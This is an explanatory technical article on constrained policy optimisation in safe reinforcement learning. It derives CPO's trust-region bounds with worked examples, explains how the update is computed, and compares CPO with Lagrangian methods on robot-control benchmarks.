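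In *Learning to Constrain Policy Optimization with Virtual Trust Region*, Le, George and colleagues (2022) varied the settings that control update size in several related algorithms, but did not vary δ in TRPO. On a pendulum task, the best fixed KL penalty averaged a score of −464 over five runs (standard deviation 426). A penalty that adjusted itself to keep the KL near a target averaged −148 (standard deviation 10). On two other tasks, the fixed penalty did slightly better. These results give limited support to Schulman and colleagues' case for controlling the KL directly.

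Le and colleagues also point out that a trust region keeps the new policy close to the old one even when the old one is bad. This can slow recovery after a harmful update. Their method adds a second trust region around a weighted combination of earlier policies. The second region has more influence when that combination seems to perform better than the latest policy. The method had the best average score on all three tasks, but its lead over the best alternative was small.

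## What does constrained policy optimisation promise?

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) adds a limit on cost to the trust-region update. An exact update can lower the return by at most TRPO's worst-case bound and exceed the cost limit by at most a matching amount. The guarantee on the return depends on a condition that can fail during training.

### Costs and limits

Achiam and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that learns to assemble a new product in a factory. Some movements it tries could damage the arm or the plant around it, or hurt people nearby. The designer can describe such a task as a constrained Markov decision process, which has a reward to maximise and one or more costs to keep under set limits.

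The cost return J_C(π) is the expected discounted sum of a cost signal under a policy. The designer chooses the highest acceptable value, the cost limit d (a different quantity from the state distribution d(s)). The problem is then

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

with one such condition for each cost. A policy that meets all the limits is feasible.

In a simple version of the factory task, the arm chooses between a fast and a careful movement at every step. A fast movement earns a reward of 2 but causes one unit of wear, which is the cost. A careful movement earns 1 and causes no wear. If the arm moves fast with probability x and γ = 0.9, its return is 10(1+x) and its cost return is 10x. Always moving fast gives a return of 20 and a cost return of 10. With d = 5, the best feasible policy moves fast half the time and has a return of 15.

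A penalty in the reward would not reliably produce this policy. If the designer subtracts w times the wear from the reward, a fast movement is worth 2−w and a careful one is worth 1. The best policy always moves fast when w is below 1 and always moves carefully when w is above 1. When w is 1, every policy scores the same. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue more generally, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that a designer cannot work out before training which penalty corresponds to a given safety requirement. Even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy does not ensure safe behaviour during training. They also expect a separate cost to be easier to reuse, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

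The costs in CPO's own experiments were almost as simple. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running round a circle of radius 10 but incurred a cost of 1 for every step it spent more than 3 units to the left or right of the centre. With a discount factor of 0.995, the cost limit of 10 allowed the robot to spend roughly 5 per cent of its discounted time outside the permitted strip.

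When a problem is small and the designer knows exactly how it works, linear programming can find the best feasible policy. For larger problems, Achiam and colleagues note that some earlier methods converged to feasible policies but did not guarantee that every policy during training would be feasible. They wanted this guarantee because a robot can do damage while it is still learning.

### The bound with the sign reversed

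The ideal update would choose the best policy whose true cost return is within the limit. But an agent can't measure a new policy's cost return without running that policy, which might be unsafe. CPO therefore estimates costs the same way TRPO estimates returns. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the extra expected cost of an action compared with the old policy's average behaviour in that state. The cost surrogate L_C(π′) predicts the change in cost return from these advantages and the old policy's state distribution.

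The error in this prediction has the same limit as before. Treating a cost as a negative reward turns the lower bound on the return into an upper bound on the cost:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) ≤ L_C(π′) + 2γε_C/(1−γ)² × E[TV]

Here ε_C is the largest absolute value of the new policy's average cost advantage in any state. The error term has the same form as in the bound on the return, because ε_C is an absolute value and the total variation distance does not depend on rewards or costs. It now has a plus sign because the bound must allow for the surrogate underestimating the cost.

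As with the return, Pinsker's and Jensen's inequalities allow √(K/2) to replace E[TV], where K is the average KL divergence.

### An update that never breaks a limit

Achiam and colleagues first used these bounds to construct an update with exact guarantees. It subtracts the allowance for error from the predicted return and adds it to the predicted cost:

maximise L(π′) − C√K

subject to J_C(π) + L_C(π′) + C_C√K ≤ d,

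where C = √2 γε/(1−γ)² and C_C = √2 γε_C/(1−γ)².

Suppose the old policy is feasible. Keeping it unchanged makes both surrogates and K zero, so it is a permitted choice with a score of zero. The best permitted policy therefore scores at least zero. Since the score is a lower bound on the true gain, the return cannot fall. The left-hand side of the constraint is an upper bound on the new cost return, so the new policy is also feasible. The same argument applies to each later update, so if the agent starts with a feasible policy and has exact values for all these quantities, every later policy is feasible and the return never falls.

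However, the steps are too small to be useful. In the two-state example, the score is approximately 0.027t − 20t², which is highest at t ≈ 0.0007. TRPO's step, to t ≈ 1, is roughly 1,500 times as long. The penalised step is guaranteed to raise the return, but only by about 0.00002, whereas a step to t = 0.1 would raise it by 0.001.

Even this small step assumes that the agent can calculate ε for each candidate policy. Replacing ε with the largest advantage of any single action would make the penalty too large to allow any step at ordinary discount factors, as in the 2016 note.

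### The CPO update

CPO removes both penalties and limits the average KL divergence instead:

maximise L(π′)

subject to J_C(π) + L_C(π′) ≤ d and E[KL(π′‖π)] ≤ δ.

The first constraint requires the current cost return plus its predicted change to be within the limit. Without this constraint, the update would be an ordinary trust-region update. A problem with several costs has one such constraint per cost.

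Removing the penalties permits much larger steps, but the new policy may now have a lower return or exceed the cost limit. The trust region limits both effects. Since K is at most δ, the penalty that CPO leaves out of the cost constraint is at most C_C√δ. This gives Proposition 2 of the 2017 paper:

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε_C/(1−γ)²

The proof has two steps:

1. The new policy satisfies the constraint in the update, so J_C(π) + L_C(π′) ≤ d.
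2. The true cost return is higher than this prediction by at most 2γε_C/(1−γ)² × √(δ/2), which equals √(2δ) × γε_C/(1−γ)².

Achiam and colleagues say the result follows directly from their earlier bounds. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) write out the argument in full for an algorithm that extends CPO to limit the probability of a high cost.

The abstract of the 2017 paper claims guarantees of "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", which matches Proposition 2 if "near" can include a large overshoot. Elsewhere, the paper makes the stronger claim that the method "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training", which is true of the penalised update but not of CPO. Achiam's doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), repeats both claims.

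CPO also does not remove the possible loss of return in TRPO. It has the same worst-case bound on the return and adds a second bound on the cost. A cost limit may happen to rule out a step that lowers the return, but if it does not, the return can fall by as much as it can in TRPO.

### The two-state example with a cost

Suppose the bad action in state B now has a cost of 1, in addition to its reward of −10. All other actions are free of cost. A trip to B costs q on average, one step later, so the cost return from A is

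J_C = 9pq / (1+0.9p)

Under the old policy, p and q are both 0.01 and the cost return is 0.0009. The cost surrogate predicts that a step of size t will raise this return by 0.0120t.

With a cost limit of 0.015, CPO takes the same step as TRPO, moving t to about 1. The predicted cost is 0.0129, which is within the limit, but the actual cost is 0.0286, almost twice the limit. The return falls by 0.132, as it did without a cost limit.

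The prediction is too low because the surrogate adds two effects that in fact multiply. At t = 1, the agent visits B about 2.5 times as often and is 13 times as likely to choose the bad action there, so the cost is about 32 times as high. The surrogate starts from the original cost and adds 1.5 times that cost for the extra visits and 12 times for the worse behaviour, so it predicts a cost only 14.5 times as high.

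A lower cost limit shortens the step:

| Cost limit | Step t | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Predicted change in return | Actual change in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 1 | 0.0129 | 0.0286 | +0.027 | −0.132 |
| 0.005 | 0.34 | 0.0050 | 0.0068 | +0.009 | −0.009 |
| 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | +0.002 | +0.001 |

With a limit of 0.005, the cost constraint stops the update well before the edge of the trust region. The overshoot shrinks from 0.0136 to 0.0018, and the loss of return from 0.132 to about 0.009. With a limit of 0.002, the return rises.

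The cost limit protects the return here because the same action causes both the cost and the loss of reward. The limit restrains the agent's behaviour in B, where the average KL divergence has little influence. If something unrelated to the reward caused the cost, the limit might shorten the step without protecting the return, or might not affect the step.

Proposition 2 is very loose in this example. At t = 1, ε_C is 0.12, because the new policy chooses the bad action 12 percentage points more often in B. The permitted overshoot is therefore 12.7 × 0.12 = 1.53, so Proposition 2 guarantees that the cost return will not exceed 1.54, while the actual cost return is 0.0286. The guarantee still rules out the worst policy, which always goes to B, always chooses the bad action, and has a cost return of 4.74.

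A designer who wants to keep the true cost below 0.015 could give CPO a lower limit as a margin. In this example, a limit of 0.0085 would be enough for the first update. To get the same assurance from Proposition 2, the designer would have to set the limit at about 0.001, barely above the current cost of 0.0009, and the step would be about seventy times shorter.

### Updates that start above the limit

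CPO's bound on the return requires the old policy's cost return to be within the limit, a condition that TRPO does not need. The proof relies on the old policy being a permitted choice. If the old policy violates the limit, every permitted policy may have a negative surrogate gain, and the proof no longer works.

Achiam and colleagues say that CPO inherits the guarantee because it is a trust-region method, but they do not state the condition that the current policy must be feasible, which later papers do state. For example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) proves similar bounds for another method, and requires the current policy to be feasible only for the bound on the return, not for the bound on the cost.

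The robot arm shows how the guarantee can fail. Suppose an error in an earlier update has left the arm moving fast 52 per cent of the time, so its cost return is 5.2, above the limit of 5. Going back to 50 per cent takes a KL divergence of 0.0008, which is within the trust region when δ = 0.001, so CPO takes the step. The return falls by 0.2, from 15.2 to 15. The bound in Proposition 1 would be a fall of only 0.08, since ε is 0.02. The return falls this far because the agent has to give up some reward to get back within the limit. Distribution shift plays no part, because the arm is always in the same state.

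Two later works offer bounds for updates that start from an infeasible policy. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) proves the usual pair of bounds for a variant of CPO when the current policy is feasible. For an infeasible policy, it adds to δ an estimate of the KL divergence needed to get back to the limit. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) gives a version for average rewards in which the extra term is the square of the violation.

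These additions allow for a longer step, but the bounds on the return still leave out the reward that the agent must give up. With a discount factor of zero, only the next reward counts, and the formula from Yang and colleagues permits no fall in return. But if the arm's cost limit is 0.5 and it moves fast 52 per cent of the time, getting back to the limit lowers its expected reward from 1.52 to 1.50. The formula in Agnihotri has the same gap. A correct bound would also include the negative surrogate gain.

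Proposition 2 does not require the current policy to be feasible. Its proof requires only that the new policy satisfy the constraints in the update, so the bound on the cost still holds when CPO brings the arm back from 52 to 50 per cent.

After a larger violation, however, the update problem may have no solution. If the arm moves fast 53 per cent of the time, getting back to 50 per cent requires a KL divergence of 0.0018, which exceeds a trust-region limit of 0.001. Neither proposition then applies, and CPO takes a recovery step intended only to reduce the cost, without regard to the reward.

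Tangri and Calliess prove a weaker bound for an exact recovery step. The old policy is always a permitted choice in such a step, so the predicted cost is no higher than the current cost. The true cost can therefore rise by at most √(2δ) × γε_C/(1−γ)². Because the cost is already over the limit when recovery starts, several recovery steps in a row could, in theory, push it further and further above the limit.

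### Do the errors add up?

Overshoots in cost do not accumulate as long as the update problem has a solution. Each update starts from the current cost return and requires the predicted new cost to be within the limit d, so an earlier overshoot leaves less room for the next step. The bound on cost is therefore the same after ten updates as after one, apart from changes in ε_C. Losses of return can still accumulate, as they can in TRPO. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.01, and both ε and ε_C equal to 1, the bounds allow ten updates starting from feasible policies to lower the return by up to 127 and leave the cost at most 12.7 above d.

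In the two-state example, CPO resets errors but does not prevent them. With a cost limit of 0.015, it follows the same path as TRPO for the first three updates. The cost return rises to 0.029, falls almost to zero and then rises to about 0.019. The agent exceeds its limit twice, though the overshoots do not accumulate.

This reasoning assumes that the agent's estimate of its current cost return is exact. If the estimate is 0.5 too low, the new cost can exceed the limit by 0.5 more than Proposition 2 allows. If the estimate is this low at every update, the agent can stay over its limit throughout training. Tangri and Calliess point out that neither their bounds nor those for CPO account for errors in estimating costs and advantages from data.

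Rare costs make such errors likely. In the two-state example, most batches of 1,000 states from the old policy contain no bad action. An agent that estimates costs only from such a batch will estimate its current cost return as zero and predict no increase. Even with a cost limit of 0.005, it will move to a t of about 1, where the true cost return is nearly six times the limit.

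## How is the CPO update computed?

CPO simplifies its update problem until a formula gives the answer, then tests the resulting step on the data. One update has five stages:

1. The agent runs the current policy and records a batch of states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. From this batch it estimates the gradient g of the reward surrogate, the gradient b of the cost surrogate, the KL curvature H, and c = J_C − d, the current cost return minus the limit.
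3. It checks whether any step in the trust region should satisfy the cost limit.
4. If so, it computes the best such step. If not, it computes a recovery step that only reduces the cost.
5. It shortens the step until the step passes a line search.

H is the matrix called F in the formula for the TRPO step. c is negative when the agent is within its limit and positive when it is over.

### The simplified problem

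Writing x for the change in the policy's parameters, Achiam and colleagues approximate the CPO update by

maximise gᵀx

subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

CPO linearises the reward and cost surrogates around the old policy. It uses a quadratic approximation for the KL divergence because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the old policy.

Suppose a policy has two parameters and H is the identity matrix, so the trust region is a circle around the current policy. Its radius is √(2δ) = 0.2 when δ = 0.02. Let g = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the agent is exactly at its limit, so c = 0.

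TRPO moves as far as it can along g. Its step is (0.2, 0), which raises the reward surrogate by 0.2 and the cost by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. CPO's step, (0.16, −0.12), has the same length but leaves the cost unchanged, since 0.6 × 0.16 − 0.8 × 0.12 = 0. In exchange, it raises the surrogate by only 0.16, a fifth less than TRPO's step.

The two-state example has only one parameter, so a cost limit could only shorten the step. With two or more parameters, CPO can also change the step's direction. Here, shortening TRPO's step would not have worked, because any movement along g raises the cost.

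### Solving for the multipliers

A neural-network policy has thousands of parameters, but the simplified problem reduces to finding two numbers. These are Lagrange multipliers, which act as prices on the constraints: λ for the trust region and ν for the cost limit. Adding the priced constraints to the objective gives

gᵀx − λ(½ xᵀHx − δ) − ν(c + bᵀx).

For fixed prices, the best step is

x = (1/λ) H⁻¹(g − νb).

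The direction of the step depends on the reward gradient minus ν times the cost gradient, and λ sets the step's length. Substituting this step into the Lagrangian leaves a problem in λ and ν alone, called the dual problem. With m cost limits, it has m + 1 unknowns.

For a single limit, the dual has an exact solution in terms of three numbers:

q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b.

If the TRPO step already satisfies the cost limit, then ν = 0 and λ = √(q/2δ), which gives the TRPO step. If a feasible step exists but TRPO's is not feasible, then

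λ = √((q − r²/s) / (2δ − c²/s)) and ν = (r + λc)/s.

In the example, q = 1, r = 0.6 and s = 1, so λ = √(0.64/0.04) = 4 and ν = 0.6. The step is ¼ × [(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8)] = (0.16, −0.12). Because ν is 0.6, raising the limit d by a small amount would increase the surrogate gain by about 0.6 times that amount.

The published formulas have δ where the formulas here have 2δ, because the paper's appendix defines the trust region without the factor of ½. Using the published formulas with the definition above would give steps of length 0.14 instead of 0.2. The CPO code in OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, uses 2δ.

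### Where the cost limit falls

In the simplified problem, the cost limit is a straight boundary with feasible steps on one side. The boundary's distance from the current policy, measured with H, is |c|/√s. If this distance is greater than the trust region's radius, √(2δ), the boundary lies outside the region. Every step in the region is then feasible if c is negative, and none is if c is positive. Otherwise the boundary cuts the region, and only part of the region is feasible.

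The table varies c in the example and leaves everything else unchanged.

| c | Feasible part of the region | Step | Surrogate gain | Predicted change in cost | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | All | (0.20, 0) | +0.20 | +0.12 | 0 |
| −0.05 | Part | (0.18, −0.08) | +0.18 | +0.05 | 0.39 |
| 0 | Part | (0.16, −0.12) | +0.16 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | Part | (0.08, −0.18) | +0.08 | −0.10 | 1.06 |
| 0.19 | Part | (−0.06, −0.19) | −0.06 | −0.19 | 3.03 |
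| 0.25 | None | (−0.12, −0.16) | −0.12 | −0.20 | none |

As c rises, the step turns away from the reward gradient and towards lower cost. Above c = 0.16, even the best feasible step lowers the reward surrogate. The bound on the return therefore requires the current policy to be feasible.

### Recovery steps

When c exceeds 0.2 in the example, no step in the trust region can bring the cost back within the limit. CPO then ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as the trust region allows:

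x = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) × H⁻¹b.

The recovery step is a TRPO step with the cost in place of the reward and the sign reversed. In the example it is (−0.12, −0.16), which lowers the cost by 0.2 and the reward surrogate by 0.12. Achiam and colleagues justify this choice by continuity. As c approaches 0.2 from below, the feasible part of the trust region shrinks to a single point, which is the recovery step.

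Opinions differ on how well recovery works. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021), which extends CPO to several agents, argues that a feasible policy is easy to recover because each update is small. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, write that recovery is often difficult and may not always work well in practice. Larger violations take longer to correct. In the example, one update can reduce the violation by at most 0.2, so an agent with c = 1 needs at least five updates and loses about 0.6 of reward. Small updates make large violations less likely, but they also slow recovery from them.

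The recovery formula covers only one cost. With several, a step that reduces one cost as fast as possible could raise another.

### Avoiding the inverse of H

The formulas contain H⁻¹, but CPO never computes this inverse. It needs only the vectors H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b, from which q, r and s follow by multiplication. Like TRPO, CPO uses the conjugate gradient method, here to find these vectors by solving Hy = g and Hy = b.

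The method starts from y = 0 and improves the solution along one direction at a time, choosing each direction so that moving along it does not undo earlier progress. Without rounding errors, it would reach the exact solution in at most as many iterations as there are parameters, but it usually gets close much sooner.

Each iteration needs one product of H and a vector, which the computer can find without storing H:

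Hv = ∇[(∇KL)ᵀv].

CPO computes the product of H, the Hessian of the average KL divergence, and a vector v by differentiating the divergence, taking the dot product of that gradient with v, and differentiating the result. This takes about as much work as computing a gradient. OpenAI's guide to TRPO recommends adding a small multiple of the identity matrix (0.1 by default) to H for numerical stability.

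Stopping early can make the update inaccurate when some parameter changes affect the policy far more than others. On a task called Grid, Yang and colleagues ran their variant of CPO with ten iterations, and it exceeded the cost limit by more than TRPO, which ignores costs. They traced this to an inaccurate H⁻¹b. With 20 iterations, the error shrank and the agent kept closer to the limit.

### The line search

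As in TRPO, the line search checks the proposed step without the simplified formulas and shortens it if it breaks a constraint. CPO also has to check the cost, because the linear formula can underestimate it. For example, suppose the probability of a costly action is a logistic function of one parameter and is currently 1 per cent. If the parameter rises by 1, the linear formula gives an increase of 1.0 percentage point, but the actual increase is 1.7 points.

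Shortening the step is a problem when the agent is over its cost limit. With c = 0.1 in the example, the full step reduces the predicted cost by exactly 0.1, so a step 80 per cent as long reduces it by only 0.08 and leaves the policy over the limit. If the full step fails for any reason, such as a KL divergence slightly above δ, every shorter step will fail a strict test of the cost limit.

OmniSafe avoids this with a looser test. If the agent is within its limit, the predicted rise in cost must not take it over. If the agent is already over the limit, the cost must not rise, but the code no longer requires the reward to improve, since getting back under the limit may mean giving some up. The code tries up to 20 step lengths, each 80 per cent of the one before, and if none passes it leaves the policy unchanged. The batch of data the agent collected is then wasted, which Zhang and colleagues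 also criticise.

Yang and colleagues compared CPO with and without the line search at δ = 0.01. Without it, the reward varied more, but the cost came within its limit slightly sooner. They attribute this to CPO usually taking shorter steps with the line search.

Implementations must also measure c and b in matching units. In OmniSafe's code, c is the average episode cost minus the limit, but b comes from the average cost advantage per step. With 1,000-step episodes, b is about 1,000 times too small relative to c, so the boundary seems about 1,000 times too far away. Unless the user rescales one of them, the code will take an ordinary TRPO step in nearly every update below the limit and a recovery step in nearly every update above it. It will rarely use the steps in between, which are the main advantage of CPO's formula.

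### Cost shaping

Achiam and colleagues expected these approximations to cause some violations, so they added a safety margin. CPO constrains a larger cost,

C⁺ = C + Δ,

where Δ is never negative. A policy that keeps the expected total of C⁺ within the limit must also keep the expected total of C within it.

In the CPO experiments, Δ was the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within 5 steps for the simplest agent and within 20 steps for the larger robots. A neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units made this prediction and was trained further on each new batch. In a task where a four-legged robot gathers apples and avoids bombs, the prediction was multiplied by 0.01. The 15-step task did not use Δ.

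The size of the margin depends on how often the agent comes near danger. With γ = 0.995, a predicted probability that averages 1 per cent adds 0.01 × 200 = 2 to the cost return, so with a limit of 10 the agent can incur a real cost of at most 8.

Shaping also makes the cost smoother. The original cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the unsafe area, so a batch contains no cost if the agent stops just short of the edge. The predicted probability rises as the agent approaches, which gives CPO a cost gradient before any violation occurs. The network can also retain what it learned from earlier batches, which helps when unsafe states are rare.

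An inaccurate prediction cannot make C⁺ smaller than C, because a probability is never negative. But it can make the margin too small, and a network that has never trained on an unsafe state has no basis for predicting one. The margin is also not derived from Proposition 2, so it isn't guaranteed to cover the possible overshoot.

### Carrying the multiplier forward

Primal-dual methods, also called Lagrangian methods, use the same kind of price but do not solve for it. They keep ν from one update to the next and adjust it according to the latest violation:

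ν_new = max(0, ν + α(J_C − d)),

where α is a learning rate. The price rises while the agent is over its limit and falls while it is under. Achiam and colleagues built such a method for comparison, with the same trust region and line search as CPO. It always takes a step of full length in the direction H⁻¹(g − νb), before any shortening by the line search.

The weakness of this design is that ν adjusts with a delay. Suppose the gradients in the two-parameter example stay the same at every update, and the agent starts at its limit with ν = 0. The correct value of ν is 0.6, which CPO finds immediately. With α = 0.01, the rate that Achiam and colleagues chose, the primal-dual agent begins with TRPO's step and raises its cost by 0.12. ν then takes about 35 updates to pass 0.6, by which time the cost is 2.9 above the limit. ν keeps rising until the cost returns to the limit, when ν is about twice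 the correct value. The cost then falls well below the limit.

A higher learning rate reduces the first overshoot but leads to overcorrection. With α = 1, the cost peaks at 0.4 above the limit after four updates. The Lagrange multiplier then climbs to 1.87, about three times the right value. At that point the agent is already within its limit, yet its next step gives up reward to reduce the cost further.

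*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains these swings with control theory. The multiplier adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control, so it peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. Curvature in the reward or the cost can damp the swings, but the example has none, so they continue indefinitely. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes the same lag, with unsafe behaviour while the multiplier is too small and excessive caution once it has grown too large.

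CPO has no such lag, but it relies heavily on its latest batch. Suppose the agent in the example is at its limit, and sampling error makes c appear as −0.1 in one batch and +0.1 in the next. CPO's multiplier then jumps from 0.14 to 1.06. The primal-dual multiplier, with α = 0.01, changes by only 0.001 per batch because it averages such errors over many updates.

Neither design handles errors in b well. If a batch contains no costly events, b may be so close to zero that a multiplier of ordinary size has little effect. OmniSafe's CPO takes a plain TRPO step when b is nearly zero and the estimated cost is within the limit.

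Overestimating b can also be dangerous. If c = 0.1 and the estimated b is twice its true size, CPO takes too small a step and removes only half the violation. Achiam and colleagues encountered unsafe steps of this general kind on their more complex robots when they estimated cost advantages from the full sequence of later costs. They prevented these steps by giving distant costs less weight. They chose a setting of 0.5, where 1 means full weight, though 0.92 worked nearly as well.

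### Where the algorithm departs from the guarantees

Propositions 1 and 2 apply to any step that meets their conditions on the KL divergence, the surrogate gain and the predicted cost, however the agent computes it.

Zhang and colleagues identify three sources of error in CPO: sampling, the linear and quadratic formulas, and conjugate gradients. If the line search were strict and used exact values, the last two would not affect either guarantee. Sampling errors can remain after the line search used in practice, as they can in TRPO.

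| Departure | Bound on the return | Bound on the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and quadratic formulas, conjugate gradients | Holds if the step passes an exact line search | Holds if the step passes an exact line search |
| Estimates from one batch | Can fail, since the true surrogate gain may be negative or the true KL above δ | Can fail, since the true cost or its predicted rise may be higher than estimated |
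| No reward test above the limit | Can fail, since the agent may give up reward | Unaffected |
| Looser cost test above the limit | Unaffected | Can fail, since the predicted cost may stay above the limit |
| Recovery step | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Cost shaping | Unaffected by the shaping itself | Applies to the shaped cost, which is at least as large as the real one |

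## Does CPO keep agents within their limits in experiments?

CPO kept simulated robots close to their cost limits in the experiments that introduced it. Two years later, it exceeded the limit on almost every task in a larger and harder set. In most tests from 2025 and 2026, CPO finished training near or below its limit, but it still exceeded the limit on some tasks.

### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues trained three simulated agents: a point mass with two controls, a four-legged "ant" with eight, and a simple humanoid with ten. In the Circle task, the agent had to run round a circle without often leaving a narrow strip. In the Gather task, it received a reward of 10 for each apple and a cost of 1 for each bomb. The humanoid attempted only the Circle task. The discount factor was 0.995 and δ was 0.01 throughout.

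| Task | Steps per episode | Episodes per update | Cost limit | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 50–65 | about 900 | 5 | 5 |
| Point-Gather | 15 | about 3,300 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 500 | about 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Ant-Gather | 500 | about 200 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | about 50 | 10 | 10 |

The limit in Point-Gather allows roughly one bomb every ten episodes. Unconstrained TRPO exceeded the limits, so getting better at the task was not enough to meet them.

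CPO brought the average cost to the limit and held it there, almost exactly in the two point-mass tasks and approximately in the other three. The point-mass tasks were the simplest. They also had by far the most episodes per update, which gave CPO the best estimates of its current cost.

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a primal-dual method, which adjusts its penalty weight on cost gradually, whereas CPO solves for the weight at each update. The primal-dual method usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. In Ant-Circle, its cost stayed near the limit until the ant learned to run, at about the 350th update. The cost then rose sharply because the weight could not increase fast enough. In the point-mass tasks, starting with a weight of 1,000 prevented violations but could greatly reduce the return.

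This is good evidence that recalculating the penalty weight helps when an agent suddenly learns a new behaviour. It is weaker evidence against primal-dual methods in general, because Achiam and colleagues tried only two learning rates for the weight, 0.001 and 0.01, and the primal-dual method is sensitive to this setting.

They also tested TRPO with a fixed penalty of 1, 5 or 50 per unit of cost. In Ant-Circle, agents trained with a penalty of 1 earned high rewards but incurred very large costs. With a penalty of 5, the agents avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward. A penalty between 1 and 5 might work, but the designer would have to find it by repeated training, whereas CPO needed only the cost limit.

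In every task except Point-Gather, the main published cost curves plot the shaped cost that CPO constrained, which is larger than the true cost. They are therefore a fair test of whether CPO controls the cost it is given, but they overstate how often the agents were unsafe.

In a separate comparison that used the true cost without shaping, CPO came close to the limit but did not fully meet it. Shaping generally improved compliance and offset almost all of the error from CPO's approximations. Achiam and colleagues present these results as learning curves averaged over seeds. The size of the remaining violations in individual runs is therefore unclear, because an average exactly at the limit can include many runs above it.

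### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues, including CPO's inventor, Achiam, built Safety Gym in 2019 to give researchers a common set of tasks. Their result for CPO was unfavourable.

The benchmark has three robots: Point, a simple robot that turns and drives; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot can be set to reach a series of goals, press the correct buttons, or push a box to a target. Each combination of robot and task has three levels of difficulty. The easiest has no dangers, and the other two make up the 18 constrained environments. Depending on the task, the dangers include marked hazard areas, fragile vases, pillars, moving objects and wrong buttons. Safety Gym rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route.

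Each step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25, so an agent may be unsafe in 2.5 per cent of steps on average. Ray and colleagues trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three seeds for each environment.

The results are scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1 on every measure. The violation score is the average cost above the limit, divided by PPO's cost above the limit. For example, if PPO's cost is 125 per episode, a violation of 0.593 corresponds to a cost of about 84. The cost rate is measured over all of training, while the return and violation are measured at the end.

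| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO's violation was about half of TRPO's, so the constraint had some effect, but CPO's agents were still far over the limit. The two Lagrangian methods, which adjust a penalty on the constrained quantity as the primal-dual method does, nearly eliminated violations but earned much less reward. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that meets the limit above any agent that does not, so CPO's higher return does not count in its favour.

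The results also varied by robot.

| Robot | CPO: return | CPO: violation | TRPO-Lagrangian: return | TRPO-Lagrangian: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1.005 | 0.353 | 0.565 | 0.014 |
| Car | 0.794 | 0.361 | 0.374 | 0.022 |
| Doggo | 0.552 | 1.065 | 0.054 | 0.019 |

On Doggo, CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did. TRPO-Lagrangian stayed close to the limit but earned only 5 per cent of PPO's return, and PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing. A robot that makes little progress towards its goals has fewer chances to encounter dangers, so the low violations on Doggo are not evidence of skilful, safe walking. The Lagrangian approach did better on Point, where TRPO-Lagrangian still earned more than half of PPO's return.

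CPO's violation score was lower at the harder of the two constrained levels (0.428, against 0.757 at the easier one), but CPO was not necessarily safer there. The harder level has more dangers and PPO's costs there are much higher, so the same score represents more unsafe steps.

Ray and colleagues suggest that approximation errors kept CPO from meeting the limit, and infer that the environments were harder than those in earlier tests. They acknowledge that the success of Lagrangian methods contradicts the 2017 result. They did not test whether approximation errors were responsible by removing one source of error at a time.

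Approximation errors cannot be the whole explanation, because TRPO-Lagrangian also relies on approximate steps and sampled data. If an agent's cost estimates repeatedly predict a larger fall in cost than the update achieves, a Lagrangian method keeps raising its Lagrange multiplier while the measured cost is above the limit, so it eventually compensates, whereas CPO calculates a new multiplier from each batch and can repeat the same mistake every time. The lag that caused the overshoot in Ant-Circle therefore also helps when the estimates are biased, because the multiplier reflects past violations as well as the current batch.

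### Later tests on robots

Belouadah and colleagues tested CPO in 2026 as one of the baselines for their algorithm, CSPO. They used nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with a limit of 25, five seeds and 10 million training steps. Some tasks penalise a walking or running robot for moving too fast, and others resemble the Goal and Button tasks of Safety Gym. The table gives results for seven of the nine tasks, averaged over the last 100 of 500 training epochs after discarding the highest and lowest quarters of the values.

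| Task | CPO: return | CPO: cost | PPO-Lagrangian: return | PPO-Lagrangian: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,056 | 19.6 | 3,134 | 24.3 |
| Humanoid | 6,213 | 18.3 | 6,415 | 25.5 |
| Hopper | 1,639 | 28.1 | 607 | 22.6 |
| PointButton | 7.0 | 25.0 | 9.1 | 24.1 |
| PointGoal | 22.6 | 26.9 | 21.8 | 22.0 |
| CarButton | 0.85 | 33.3 | 0.52 | 25.8 |
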